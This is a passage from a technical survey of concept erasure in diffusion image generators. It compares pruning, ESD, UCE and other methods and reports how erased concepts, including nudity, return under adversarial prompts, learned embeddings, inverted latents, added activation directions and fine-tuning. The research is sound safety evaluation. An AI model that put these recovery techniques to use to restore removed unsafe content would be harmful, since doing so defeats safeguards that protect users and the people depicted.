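minimise E ‖ε_{θ⊙M}(z_t, c) − ε_target‖² over M

Here θ holds the original weights, M holds a 1 or a 0 for each of them, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The target is the same as in ESD or Concept Ablation. Gradient descent can't train entries that are only 0 or 1, so during training each entry of M takes a value between 0 and 1, given by 1 / (1 + exp(−10m)), where m is a trainable number that starts at 1. After training, any weight whose entry in M is 0.5 or below becomes zero, and the rest return to their original values.

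ESD could lower a weight from 0.5 to 0.45, but this method can only keep or delete it. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Ordinary prompts (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | P4D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 40 | 86 | 87 |
| Concept Ablation | 37 | 83 | 74 |
| Pruning with Concept Ablation's loss | 17 | 64 | 58 |
| ESD | 20 | 60 | 61 |
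| Pruning with ESD's loss | 5 | 14 | 18 |

With ESD's loss, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 13.6 after pruning and 14.3 after fine-tuning, so this robustness did not come from ruining the model's image quality. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, published at NeurIPS, claims in its abstract an improvement of about 30% for nudity and art styles. The improvement was smaller for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 36% of prompts after pruning, compared with 42% after ESD and 26% after UCE. For parachutes, P4D succeeded more often against the pruned model (26%) than against ESD (18%). Each object had only 50 prompts, so the smallest of these gaps amount to three or four images.

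The pruned model's concept neurons were also less sensitive to adversarial prompts than ESD's, which fits the idea that pruning severs a path. Sparsity may also be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues deleted the smallest 10% of all weights before or after ordinary ESD, and both versions resisted adversarial prompts better than ESD alone, though worse than the trained switches. They did not test fine-tuning the same few weights without setting them to zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from zeroing the weights and how much from choosing them well.

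The choice of which weights to prune matters. Yang and colleagues deleted about 0.0012% of the weights, a hundredth of ConceptPrune's 0.12%, but reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity, relative to ESD, far more than ConceptPrune did.

### ConceptPrune on newer models

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, re-implemented ConceptPrune and several other methods on newer models, including SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four steps. The table shows how often a classifier still found the erased concept and the Fréchet Inception Distance, both averaged over four edits, which erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. It also lists the classifier result for churches separately.

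| Model | Method | All four concepts (%) | Churches (%) | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 26.7 | 40.0 | 87.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ConceptPrune | 48.7 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Concept Acupuncturist | 4.6 | 4.0 | 82.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ESD | 58.4 | 98.0 | 81.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ConceptPrune | 22.1 | 58.0 | 197.3 |
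| Stable Diffusion XL | Concept Acupuncturist | 10.8 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | ESD | 71.8 | 96.4 | 37.5 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | ConceptPrune | 55.0 | 78.4 | 37.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | Concept Acupuncturist | 30.9 | 29.6 | 30.5 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, ConceptPrune removed the concept more effectively than ESD but badly damaged the pictures. It also outperformed ESD on SDXL-Turbo, with about the same distance, but left the concept in more than half of the pictures.

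The result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the most puzzling, since that model is almost the same as the one ConceptPrune was built for. Churches remained in 72% of pictures, compared with 1.9% in the 2024 paper. A stricter classifier can't easily explain this, because ESD did slightly better in the new test than in its own paper (40.0% compared with 54.2%). Either ConceptPrune depends heavily on its prompts and settings, or the re-implementation was poor. Xiahou and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent replication would be more informative than either number.

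They also found that ConceptPrune resisted adversarial prompts best. On SDXL-Turbo, only 1.35% of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts produced nudity after ConceptPrune, compared with 5.97% after their own method. But they had optimised those prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reused them on SDXL-Turbo. On the unedited SDXL-Turbo, the reused prompts produced nudity 36.6% of the time, while the benchmark's ordinary nudity prompts did so 88.4% of the time. After ConceptPrune, the ordinary prompts still produced nudity 28.8% of the time. Because the adversarial prompts were less effective than ordinary ones, we can infer little from them about how well the pruned model would resist prompts optimised for it.

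### Pruning whole neurons in Flux

In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) pruned FLUX.1-Schnell, a fast version of Flux with 12 billion weights. They trained switches for whole neurons, because a switch for every weight would have been far too many to train. Yet when Zhang and colleagues later tested double projections on Flux, they wrote that models which predict velocities had no direct support for pruning.

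Their loss looks only at the finished picture. If F(x_T, c) is the picture that a model makes from starting noise x_T and prompt c, they minimise

‖F_new(x_T, c) − F_old(x_T, ∅)‖² + β ‖F_new(x_T, c′) − F_old(x_T, c′)‖²

where c names the target, ∅ is the empty prompt, c′ is a prompt to preserve, and β sets the weight of preservation. SDD also replaces the target with the empty prompt, but it matches the predictions at each step. Here the pruned model may take any path that ends in the right picture. The price is that training has to pass gradients back through every generation step. To save memory, they keep only the picture at each step and recompute the rest when needed.

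The two pictures in the loss's first term can differ in much besides the target. If the empty prompt produces a beach and the target prompt produces a gun on a table, the loss also rewards deleting neurons that generate tables. The team therefore trained on prompts whose backgrounds stayed consistent.

Pruning cut recognition of film and comic characters from 100% to 10%, while ESD left it at 81% and Concept Ablation at 11%. Recognition of art styles fell from 37% to 1%. A classifier still found guns, knives and drugs in 43% of pictures after pruning, compared with at least 78% after every other method. The Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 40.4 to between 41.5 and 44.4. Pruning with a learned mask therefore works on this kind of model, though less completely for weapons and drugs.

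### Masks that change during training

Other recent methods use masks to decide which weights to fine-tune, without setting them to zero. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) re-estimates which weights matter to the concept throughout training, whereas SalUn picks them once at the start. The 2026 method also adds one of two penalties. The first reduces the number of weights that strongly influence the concept, which is close to pruning. The second makes the noise prediction less sensitive to those weights without reducing their number.

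*Sculpting Memory* (2025) combines a changing mask with a loss for removing several concepts, partly because removing them one after another had been unstable. It lists protection against adversarial prompts and "irreversible unlearning" as future work. Readers can therefore tell little from the word "mask" about how permanent an edit is. Even for true pruning, Chavhan and colleagues call the removal permanent, while Yang and colleagues present it as recoverable, since anyone who kept the original weights can restore them.

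### Does a concept sit in a few weights?

Pruning works best if a concept depends on a small set of weights that do little else. The published counts seem to support this, but they vary widely. ConceptPrune's 0.12% is about a million of the denoiser's 860 million weights, and Yang and colleagues' 0.0012% is about ten thousand. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) traces the concept of parachutes to six "Unit Neurons" and removes it completely by updating them. These units are large, with 11.17 million weights in total. Chavhan and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, while Yang and colleagues use it to mean a whole channel, so counts of neurons can't be used to compare methods.

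These counts show how many weights a developer needs to change to stop a concept from appearing, not how many weights store it. When Yang and colleagues erased a style, most of the weights they deleted were in the value matrices of cross-attention, so the edit may have cut off the name "Van Gogh" and left the ability to paint like him in other layers. *TEA* (2026), by contrast, states that concept-related weights are spread broadly across the U-Net's layers, and edits only the text encoder for that reason. Both can be right, because a concept that is spread widely may still depend on a few connections.

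There is stronger evidence that neurons serve several concepts at once. When Yang and colleagues deleted just the top concept neuron in each layer, erasure improved, but the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 14.3 to 17.3. Deleting individual weights did not have this effect. Shi and colleagues describe the same collateral damage in earlier methods that suppress neurons, and OrthoEraser tries to avoid it by finding harmless features to protect. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues that additive edits disturb the angles between neurons. This argument also applies to pruning, because deleting a weight is the same as adding its negative.

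Some methods avoid the problem of shared neurons by using a sparse autoencoder to find features instead. *PEAK* (2026) compares feature activations for prompts with and without the target, much as ConceptPrune compares weights. It then trains the model to suppress the target's features while preserving the others. Concept Acupuncturist uses a similar comparison to choose one cross-attention block, then fine-tunes that block to reproduce its output with the target's features suppressed.

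Xiahou and colleagues measured how selectively different edits change such features. A score of 1 means that an edit changed only the target's features, while 0.5 can mean that it changed nothing or that it changed target and unrelated features equally. ConceptPrune scored 0.58 and their own method 0.90. They acknowledge that the score may favour methods built on sparse autoencoders. Still, ConceptPrune made large changes to the features of unrelated prompts, as one would expect if it had deleted shared weights.

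Some concepts are also harder to isolate than others. In Xiahou and colleagues' examples, suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove them. The main features for nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks, and erasing both concepts together worked as well as erasing each alone. The main features for churches and parachutes were in the same block, and when both concepts were erased, the success rate for churches dropped from 80% to 64%.

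## Can the concept return while the weights stay as they are?

Tests other than optimised prompts can also recover a concept without changing any weights, and they reveal more about what an edit left in the network. An optimised prompt can act only through the text encoder and the cross-attention layers, but a half-finished picture of a church, for example, reaches the rest of the denoiser directly.

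### Seven edits under the same probes

In a paper whose final version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, Lu and colleagues applied the same recovery probes to all seven of their edited models. They used a classifier only for the ten objects and judged the three artists' styles by CLIP score, so the percentages in this table don't cover styles. Every column except the last gives the share of pictures in which the classifier's top prediction was the erased object. The last column gives accuracy on concepts the edit should have left alone.

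| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Optimised prompt | Learned vector | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
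| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The seven edits give similar results with ordinary prompts. With a vector learned by textual inversion (here from 100 pictures of each concept), their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%.

Dividing each model's recovery rate by its accuracy on other concepts roughly corrects for general damage. For learned vectors, this gives 95% for UCE, 92% for ESD-x, 81% for RECE, 45% for ESD-u, 12% for STEREO, 10% for the task vector and 1% for gradient ascent. With the right vector, the UCE model draws an erased object nearly as reliably as an object nobody tried to erase. The rate for gradient ascent is still very low after the correction, so general damage can't be the whole reason the learned vector fails there.

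RECE's adversarial search cut the success rate of optimised prompts by almost three quarters compared with UCE, but cut that of learned vectors by less than a fifth. After RECE, there is usually still an embedding that restores the old keys and values, and a search over vectors may find it even if no real prompt produces it.

ESD may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, whereas the original paper used 1,000. A longer edit might have left less of the concept to recover. Their appendix also lists 200 training steps for UCE, which involves no training, so it is unclear how they made that edit.

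### Half-finished and masked pictures

In the completion probe, the original model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it, using a prompt that still names the erased object. With ESD-x as the edited model, the classifier found the object in 55% of pictures when the original model ran the first 10 steps. If ESD-x had reached its training target exactly, guidance would have pushed the picture away from the object at every remaining step.

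A half-finished picture carries much information about the object, so a network that had never learned about churches might still sharpen a church-shaped blur into something a classifier labels as a church. The model unlearned by gradient ascent serves as a crude control. Given the same kind of half-finished picture, it completed the object only 3.2% of the time. The blur alone is evidently not enough, at least for a network that damaged, so most of what UCE and ESD-x produced must have come from their own weights.

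STEREO did very well against both optimised prompts (3.7%) and learned vectors (6.3%). When the original model ran the first five denoising steps, STEREO completed the object in 3.2% of pictures. When the original model ran the first ten, this rose to 21.2%, or 40% of STEREO's accuracy on other concepts. The edit seems better at stopping the denoiser from starting to draw the object than from finishing it. RECE also completed the object far more often than its result on optimised prompts would suggest, so prompt searches had missed a weakness in both methods.

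The results from masked pictures are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the erased object and had each edited model fill it in. A classifier then recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, against 78% for the unedited model. But the square covered only about a fifth of the picture, so the classifier may have recognised an object such as a fire-red garbage truck from the uncovered part. The high rates therefore may not mean that every edit failed, even gradient ascent.

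Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP scores on the masked area alone, which makes them more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE and ESD-x about 27, the task vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this measure, STEREO filled in the least of the object. The task vector's score is fairly high for an edit that resisted learned vectors so well. In some examples, the model edited with the task vector filled the gap with a recognisable piece of the erased concept.

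### Adding noise, or a classifier

Some samplers add a little fresh noise after each denoising step. Lu and colleagues' probe adds more than usual. They hypothesize that the extra noise may move the image off its normal path to a point where the edited network can still draw the concept. They also sketch a proof that the added noise gives the concept a non-zero chance of returning. But a non-zero chance can be tiny, and the proof assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is the point in question.

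In the experiment, a sampler with an ordinary amount of noise gave 13.8% recognition for ESD-u, 20.6% for ESD-x and 18.3% for UCE. The probe raised these to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. The probe also makes 24 attempts at each prompt and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept, and this repetition alone could explain most of the gain. An edited model that produced the concept in 3.6% of independent attempts, as ESD-x did with ordinary prompts, would produce it at least once in 24 attempts 58% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and some concepts come back much more easily than others.

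In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the noise probe on a different set of edits, with one attempt per prompt. It brought back objects 9% of the time and never brought back styles. Extra noise can therefore show that an erased concept is still recoverable, but it is an unreliable way to produce a particular picture.

The NeurIPS version adds a stronger probe. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then use its gradient to nudge each latent towards the concept. They report traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, and its gradient adds some of that information at every step. A church recovered this way is therefore weaker evidence that the model retained the concept than one that appears with extra noise alone.

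### Avoidance or destruction?

Lu and colleagues use these results to separate guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. The probability that a model produces image x from prompt c is

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to produce image x with no prompt, and P(c | x) is how well x fits prompt c under the model. Avoidance changes P(c | x), so the model might still draw a church from an empty prompt. Destruction lowers P(x) for every image of a church but doesn't change how the word "church" steers generation.

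In the formula for classifier-free guidance, avoidance changes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, while destruction changes the prediction without the prompt. Lu and colleagues' main examples of avoidance are UCE and both versions of ESD. Their main examples of destruction are gradient ascent and the task vector.

They found a second difference by saving models partway through the edit and prompting each one with the concept's name. With gradient ascent and the task vector, pictures of the concept deteriorated gradually and drifted towards a neighbouring concept. With ESD, the pictures changed more abruptly, and the replacements were as varied as pictures made without a prompt. Both patterns follow from the definitions. If the word "church" still guides the model towards churches but the edit has made churches unlikely, the model should produce the nearest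 thing that is still likely. If the word no longer guides the model, it can produce a picture of anything.

The distinction explains the two ends of the table well, but several methods do not fit it. STEREO looks like destruction when probed with a learned vector, but much less so when probed with a half-finished picture. The task vector method resists both probes, yet the edited model can still fill in the concept in masked pictures. ESD-u falls between the two groups under learned vectors. Under added noise, the concept returned more often with ESD-u than with UCE, which reverses their usual order. Lu and colleagues accept that the dichotomy is not absolute. The corrected rates for learned vectors run from 95% down to 1%, with ESD-u near the middle, and look more like a scale with two clusters than two separate kinds of edit.

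The definition also differs from what the methods do. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on captioned pictures, so their loss raises the error when the prompt names the concept. Any fall in P(x) is then a side effect of prompted and unprompted predictions sharing weights. The recovery rates are also only indirect evidence about P(x). Every probe in the table could fail to recover the concept, even if P(x) had not fallen, because the prompt steers the model so strongly away from the concept that it does not complete even a half-finished picture of it.

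This last possibility matters because the completion probe keeps the concept's name in the prompt. If an edit works by avoidance, the name triggers that avoidance. An empty prompt should therefore recover more of the concept, and some evidence suggests that it does.

### Choosing the starting noise

A sampler that adds no fresh noise turns each starting latent into one particular picture. Inversion runs this process backwards, from a picture to the starting latent that would produce it. Rusanovsky (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, inverted pictures of six erased concepts across nine erasure methods. The edited models could still generate high-quality pictures of the concepts from these starting latents.

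The existence of such a latent proves little by itself, because deterministic generation is close to reversible. Almost any picture has some starting latent that leads near it, perhaps even a picture of something the model has never learned. The second measurement, of how likely the latent is, makes the result interesting. If an edit had really made churches improbable, only latents that random sampling would almost never produce should lead to them. Rusanovsky found that these latents were about as likely as those of ordinary pictures.

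A typical length is not conclusive evidence either, because a high-dimensional vector can have a typical length and still be very unusual in other ways. It does count against the strong claim that the edit destroyed the concept, leaving no ordinary input that makes the model produce it.

Weng (2026), in *M-ErasureBench*, also used inverted latents and varied the accompanying prompt. With an empty prompt or just the word "image", the concept came back more than half the time in nearly all object categories. Recovery fell below half only when the prompt named the target, and only for a few categories such as deer and horse. Even without access to the edited model's weights, an empty prompt brought recovery above half in most categories.

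The avoidance account predicts the advantage of the empty prompt, because a prompt that omits the concept's name gives the model nothing to steer away from. But a latent obtained by inverting a picture already contains much of that picture, so a high recovery rate doesn't measure how much of the concept the weights kept. The difference in recovery between prompts is better evidence, since the latent supplies the same information in each case.

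### Adding a direction from the original model

SAE-Audit, a method from Shi, Wei and colleagues, restores a little of the signal that the edit removed from the model's activations and tests whether the model draws the concept again.

They start with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, for example a cat in one and a dog in the other. The difference between the original model's activations for the two prompts is its response to "cat". A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the original model, breaks this response into features, so that the same features can be measured in both models. Each feature gets two scores:

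A = |μ_old| / s

R = μ_new / μ_old, limited to values between 0 and 1

Here μ_old and μ_new are the feature's average response to the target in the original and edited models, and s is how much the original response varies between prompts and seeds. A is high for features that respond to the target consistently. R is the fraction of that response left after the edit. SAE-Audit ranks features by A(1 − R), which favours those that responded consistently before the edit and respond much less after it. If a feature's original response averages 2 with a spread of 0.5, A is 4. If the edit cuts the average to 0.5, R is 0.25 and the feature scores 3.

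The 30 top-ranked features, at their original strengths, define a direction v at each of three places in the denoiser. During generation, the audit replaces the activations h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. The direction is the same for every prompt, seed and position in the picture. As a control, Shi and colleagues assign the same strengths to randomly chosen features.

The audit covered six methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of the methods (UCE, ESD-x, MACE, SPEED and the newer SDErasure) change only cross-attention. The sixth, ESD-u, changes only the other layers. The audit used only prompts and seeds for which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not, so every recovery rate would be zero without the added direction. Eleven of the 78 combinations of method and concept had too few such cases to test.

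The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the concept again. A dash marks a combination that could not be tested.

| Concept | Unedited model | UCE | ESD-x | MACE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 76 | 74 | 62 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 100 | 62 | 96 | 34 | 79 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 92 | 69 | 56 | 18 |
| Nudity | 91 | 59 | 71 | 77 | 48 |
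| Van Gogh's style | 68 | 15 | 12 | — | 0 |
| Monet's style | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kirchner's style | 89 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Seurat's style | 84 | 78 | 94 | 91 | 55 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Stormtrooper | 100 | 35 | 78 | 31 | 50 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 55 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| ASICS logo | 78 | 27 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Random directions brought the erased concept back at most 8% of the time with these four methods, but with SDErasure they brought back bicycles 44% of the time. That edit seems so fragile that almost any disturbance can undo it.

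ESD-u was the hardest of the four to reverse for cats, fire hydrants and nudity, which fits Lu and colleagues' results with learned vectors. One reason to expect this is that UCE, ESD-x and MACE change only cross-attention layers, so a signal added beyond the edited matrices passes through the original layers for drawing cats, some of which ESD-u has changed. But trucks and bicycles also returned readily under ESD-u, so editing outside cross-attention does not reliably prevent this kind of recovery.

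### How much the audit supports

These figures are exploratory. Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, with two rules for choosing where in the denoiser to add the direction, and the table shows the better result for each combination. They call a concept recovered if the chosen direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. They recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations with one rule and in 37 with the other. Taking the better result for each combination gives 40, only three more than the more successful rule alone. The larger problem is that earlier results on the same test scenes had influenced the design, and that the runs with the more successful rule came later and reused those scenes.

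The test set was also small: each figure comes from at most 40 pictures, all of one type of scene. When Shi and colleagues fixed the method in advance and tried new scenes for cats and UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none of 48 with random directions. That rate is 15%, compared with the earlier 76%, and it misses their own 20-point margin. The difference from random is unlikely to be due to chance, but 15% is the better guide to how often a cat returns under this method.

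Human raters found recognisable cats more often than the strict detector did. Three raters looked at a sample of cat pictures from the UCE model, and 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random directions. The detector may miss cats that people can see, or the sample may have come from easier scenes.

Elsewhere the detector erred in the other direction. All four 100% results for bicycles come from pictures in which repeated bicycle frames crowd out the person the prompt asked for. Some pictures counted as cats showed only patches of fur. Seurat's style was detected more often after ESD-x and MACE with the added direction than in the unedited model's own pictures, but the detector did not reliably distinguish Seurat from pointillism in general, so a texture of dots would be enough to count. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also kept the scene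 roughly intact by a CLIP measure, but this does not show that the picture contains a proper cat.

The rates for styles may be low because a direction made from a few features describes brushwork poorly. When Shi and colleagues instead added the full average difference in activations, without selecting features, recovery of styles rose from 24% to 37%, and the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. On objects, this dense direction did much worse than the sparse one, at 20% against 68%. The table therefore shows that the sparse direction suits objects better than styles, but not that edits remove styles more deeply.

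The hardest question is where the recovered concept comes from. Every direction carries information from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that adding the direction could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, so some of the information about cats must be in the direction. But one fixed direction, added equally at every position, contains no picture of a cat and no instructions for placing one in a new scene, so the edited network has to supply the rest. Finding out how much it supplies would require adding the same direction to a model that never learned about cats. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the edited model retained.

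The recovery is better established than the features behind it. When both models received identical inputs, the response to "cat" still weakened under UCE, but the top-ranked features were mostly different. Features picked by a rule from SAeUron, a method that erases concepts by suppressing features, brought cats back in 21 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for SAE-Audit's own choice. Many directions can apparently restore the concept, and nobody has shown that the model stores it in any of them.

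There is little evidence so far from newer models. Shi and colleagues tested one case, a fast version of Flux from which the English springer had been erased with double projections. The dog returned in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction and 8 of 48 with a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Pruned models

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a pruning method. Liu and Zhang (2025) included ConceptPrune in *Erased or Dormant?*, but their probes change the weights. The papers on ConceptPrune and the trained switches tested their own models with optimised prompts, which work only through the text.

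That leaves pruning's main claim only partly tested. Neither a learned vector nor a half-finished picture can restore a zeroed weight, but either could still lead the network to produce the concept through weights that the pruning missed. A half-finished picture would be the better test because it does not depend on the concept's name. An added direction, however, can enter the network after the pruned weights and supply the signal they used to produce, so even pruning exactly the right weights would not protect against it if the later layers can still draw the concept.

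## Can the concept return when the weights are changed again?

People who download an image model often train it further, usually for harmless reasons such as teaching it a product or a drawing style. This changes the edited weights or the weights around them, which can bring back an erased concept even if nobody wants it. Users can also fine-tune some models without having the weights, through services sold by companies that keep the models private. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that suppressed content could reappear after training on benign pictures, and warns that these services are also at risk.

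### Training on other concepts

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each method on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (violence, hate, harassment and self-harm). They then trained the edited models for 1,000 steps on pictures from the same broad category as the target, but without the target itself. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities.

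The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier found the erased concept, before and after this further training. SHS is short for Scissorhands.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | — |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
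| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The object results are the most surprising, because the new training pictures showed other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters. After EraseDiff, training on these pictures raised recognition of cars, ships and birds from almost 0% to almost 100%.

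The model must have recovered the erased faces rather than relearned them. It can't learn what one actor looks like from pictures of ten other people, so it must have kept most of what it needed to draw the erased faces.

UCE is the clear exception, because the celebrities and objects it erased hardly came back. Its result for unsafe content means much less, because UCE had barely erased that content. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts for which at least 70% of sample pictures had been classed as inappropriate, and 64.9% of UCE's pictures were still classed that way before any further training. SalUn had also barely erased objects and unsafe content. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the edit left the model unable to generate any pictures properly.

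MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning, ranked between UCE and the other methods for resurgence of celebrities but showed no resurgence of objects. The Iron Man results are less precise than the others because they come from only five prompts.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed much the same contrast. Recognition of celebrities erased with ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, while recognition of those erased with UCE rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. ESD was also the only one of the seven methods for which resurgence became more severe as more concepts were erased. Very little training can be enough to bring concepts partly back. In one test, 20 steps brought recognition of ten celebrities erased with MACE to 12%.

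Erased objects occasionally appeared when the prompt asked for something else. In one case, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. This happened for less than 1% of prompts with every method, which is too rare to be a practical way for a concept to return.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased concepts returned, in their case after fine-tuning on a sequence of ten other concepts. This happened even when the new prompts were unrelated to the erased concept.

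### Does it matter which layers change?

UCE was tested somewhat differently from the other methods. Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained the UCE model with LoRA, as they did the others, and found no resurgence. They then trained all of its weights, which gave the result in the table. They also tried training only the cross-attention layers, which contain everything UCE had edited, but this was no better at bringing back 100 erased celebrities. Recognition was 0.1% after cross-attention training and 0.3% after full training.

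Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE may be robust because its edit is confined to cross-attention. That can't be the whole explanation, since the version of ESD in their main test also appears to have edited only cross-attention, and the celebrities it had erased returned almost completely. They also conjecture that UCE benefits from mapping the target's name directly to a broader concept, which MACE does only indirectly. None of their tests isolates the effect of this mapping.

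One test varied which layers ESD edited, using a single celebrity and Iron Man. Editing the cross-attention layers reduced later resurgence more than editing the other layers, and editing all of them helped only slightly more. Tests with learned vectors gave the opposite result, as ESD-u, which edits the other layers, was much harder to undo than ESD-x, which edits cross-attention. The comparison is loose because the concepts differed, but it suggests that a developer choosing between the variants would have to decide whether to guard more against later weight changes or against learned vectors.

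UCE shows the same conflict more strongly. Its erasure survived further training better than that of any other method in the table, yet learned vectors brought back most of the objects it had erased. The absence of erased celebrities after further training is therefore poor evidence that the model can no longer draw them.

### Scissorhands and pruned weights

Scissorhands is the closest of the seven methods to pruning. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter most to the target, as SalUn does, and then fine-tunes them. Because those weights keep changing during the edit, its 89.3% for celebrities is weak evidence of what happens to weights that a developer sets to zero and leaves there.

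A 2026 study found that the zeros left by pruning mark where the removed weights were, and it raised average accuracy on erased objects from 8% to 54% without data or retraining. Pruning may prevent any prompt from using the removed weights, but it does not protect against someone who can edit the model file.

### Training on the erased concept

UCE looks much less durable when the new training includes the erased concept. The first version of *Erased or Dormant?* reports two tests of UCE and ESD on ten objects and five artists' styles. In one, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the edited model on pictures of the erased concept with DreamBooth, a standard method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few examples. In the other, they trained the model without pictures towards a noise prediction that favours the concept, which is roughly ESD in reverse.

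The rows for objects give the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised. The rows for styles give CLIP similarity.

| Edit | Unedited model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, objects | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE, objects | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| ESD, styles | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 |
| UCE, styles | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

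(Some of the paper's printed averages don't match its rows. The first two figures for UCE's styles are averages of the rows, and the paper's text gives 59.03% where the rows for UCE under reversed ESD average 48.8%.)

Both methods are reversible in practice. Restoring one object on a single consumer graphics card took about four minutes with examples and six with reversed ESD. However, the object was a cassette player, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the unedited model's pictures, so there was little to restore.

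It is harder to say whether the concepts had survived the edit, because DreamBooth can also teach a model something it never knew. Some results look like relearning. After UCE, training on example pictures raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the unedited model's 77.25%, which suggests that the model learned much of the concept from the new pictures. For golf balls, which UCE had mostly failed to erase, the same training lowered recognition from 68.5% to 15%.

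The style scores appear to show the same pattern. After ESD and training on examples, Caravaggio scored 0.971, against 0.226 for the unedited model. A score of 0.971 is far above the usual range for CLIP similarity between a picture and a caption, so the measurement may be wrong.

Liu and Zhang did not run the same training on a model that had never learned the objects, a control that could settle this. They did give the same training to models edited with ESD and UCE, but which edit did better varied from object to object, so the 11-point gap between the averages for objects is weak evidence that either edit is better.

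Reversed ESD may have the same problem even though it uses no pictures. The edited model learns from a noise prediction, and the paper is unclear about which model supplies it. The text refers to signals within the erased model, while the formula uses the symbol for a model other than the edited one. A model that had fully learned ESD's target could not restore churches this way, because the word "church" would already steer it away from them, and amplifying that effect would push the picture further away. Since reversed ESD brought objects back to the unedited model's level, the original model probably served as the teacher, or ESD was far from reaching its target. If the original was the teacher, the edited model could have copied the concept from it, and the test shows little about what the edited weights had kept.

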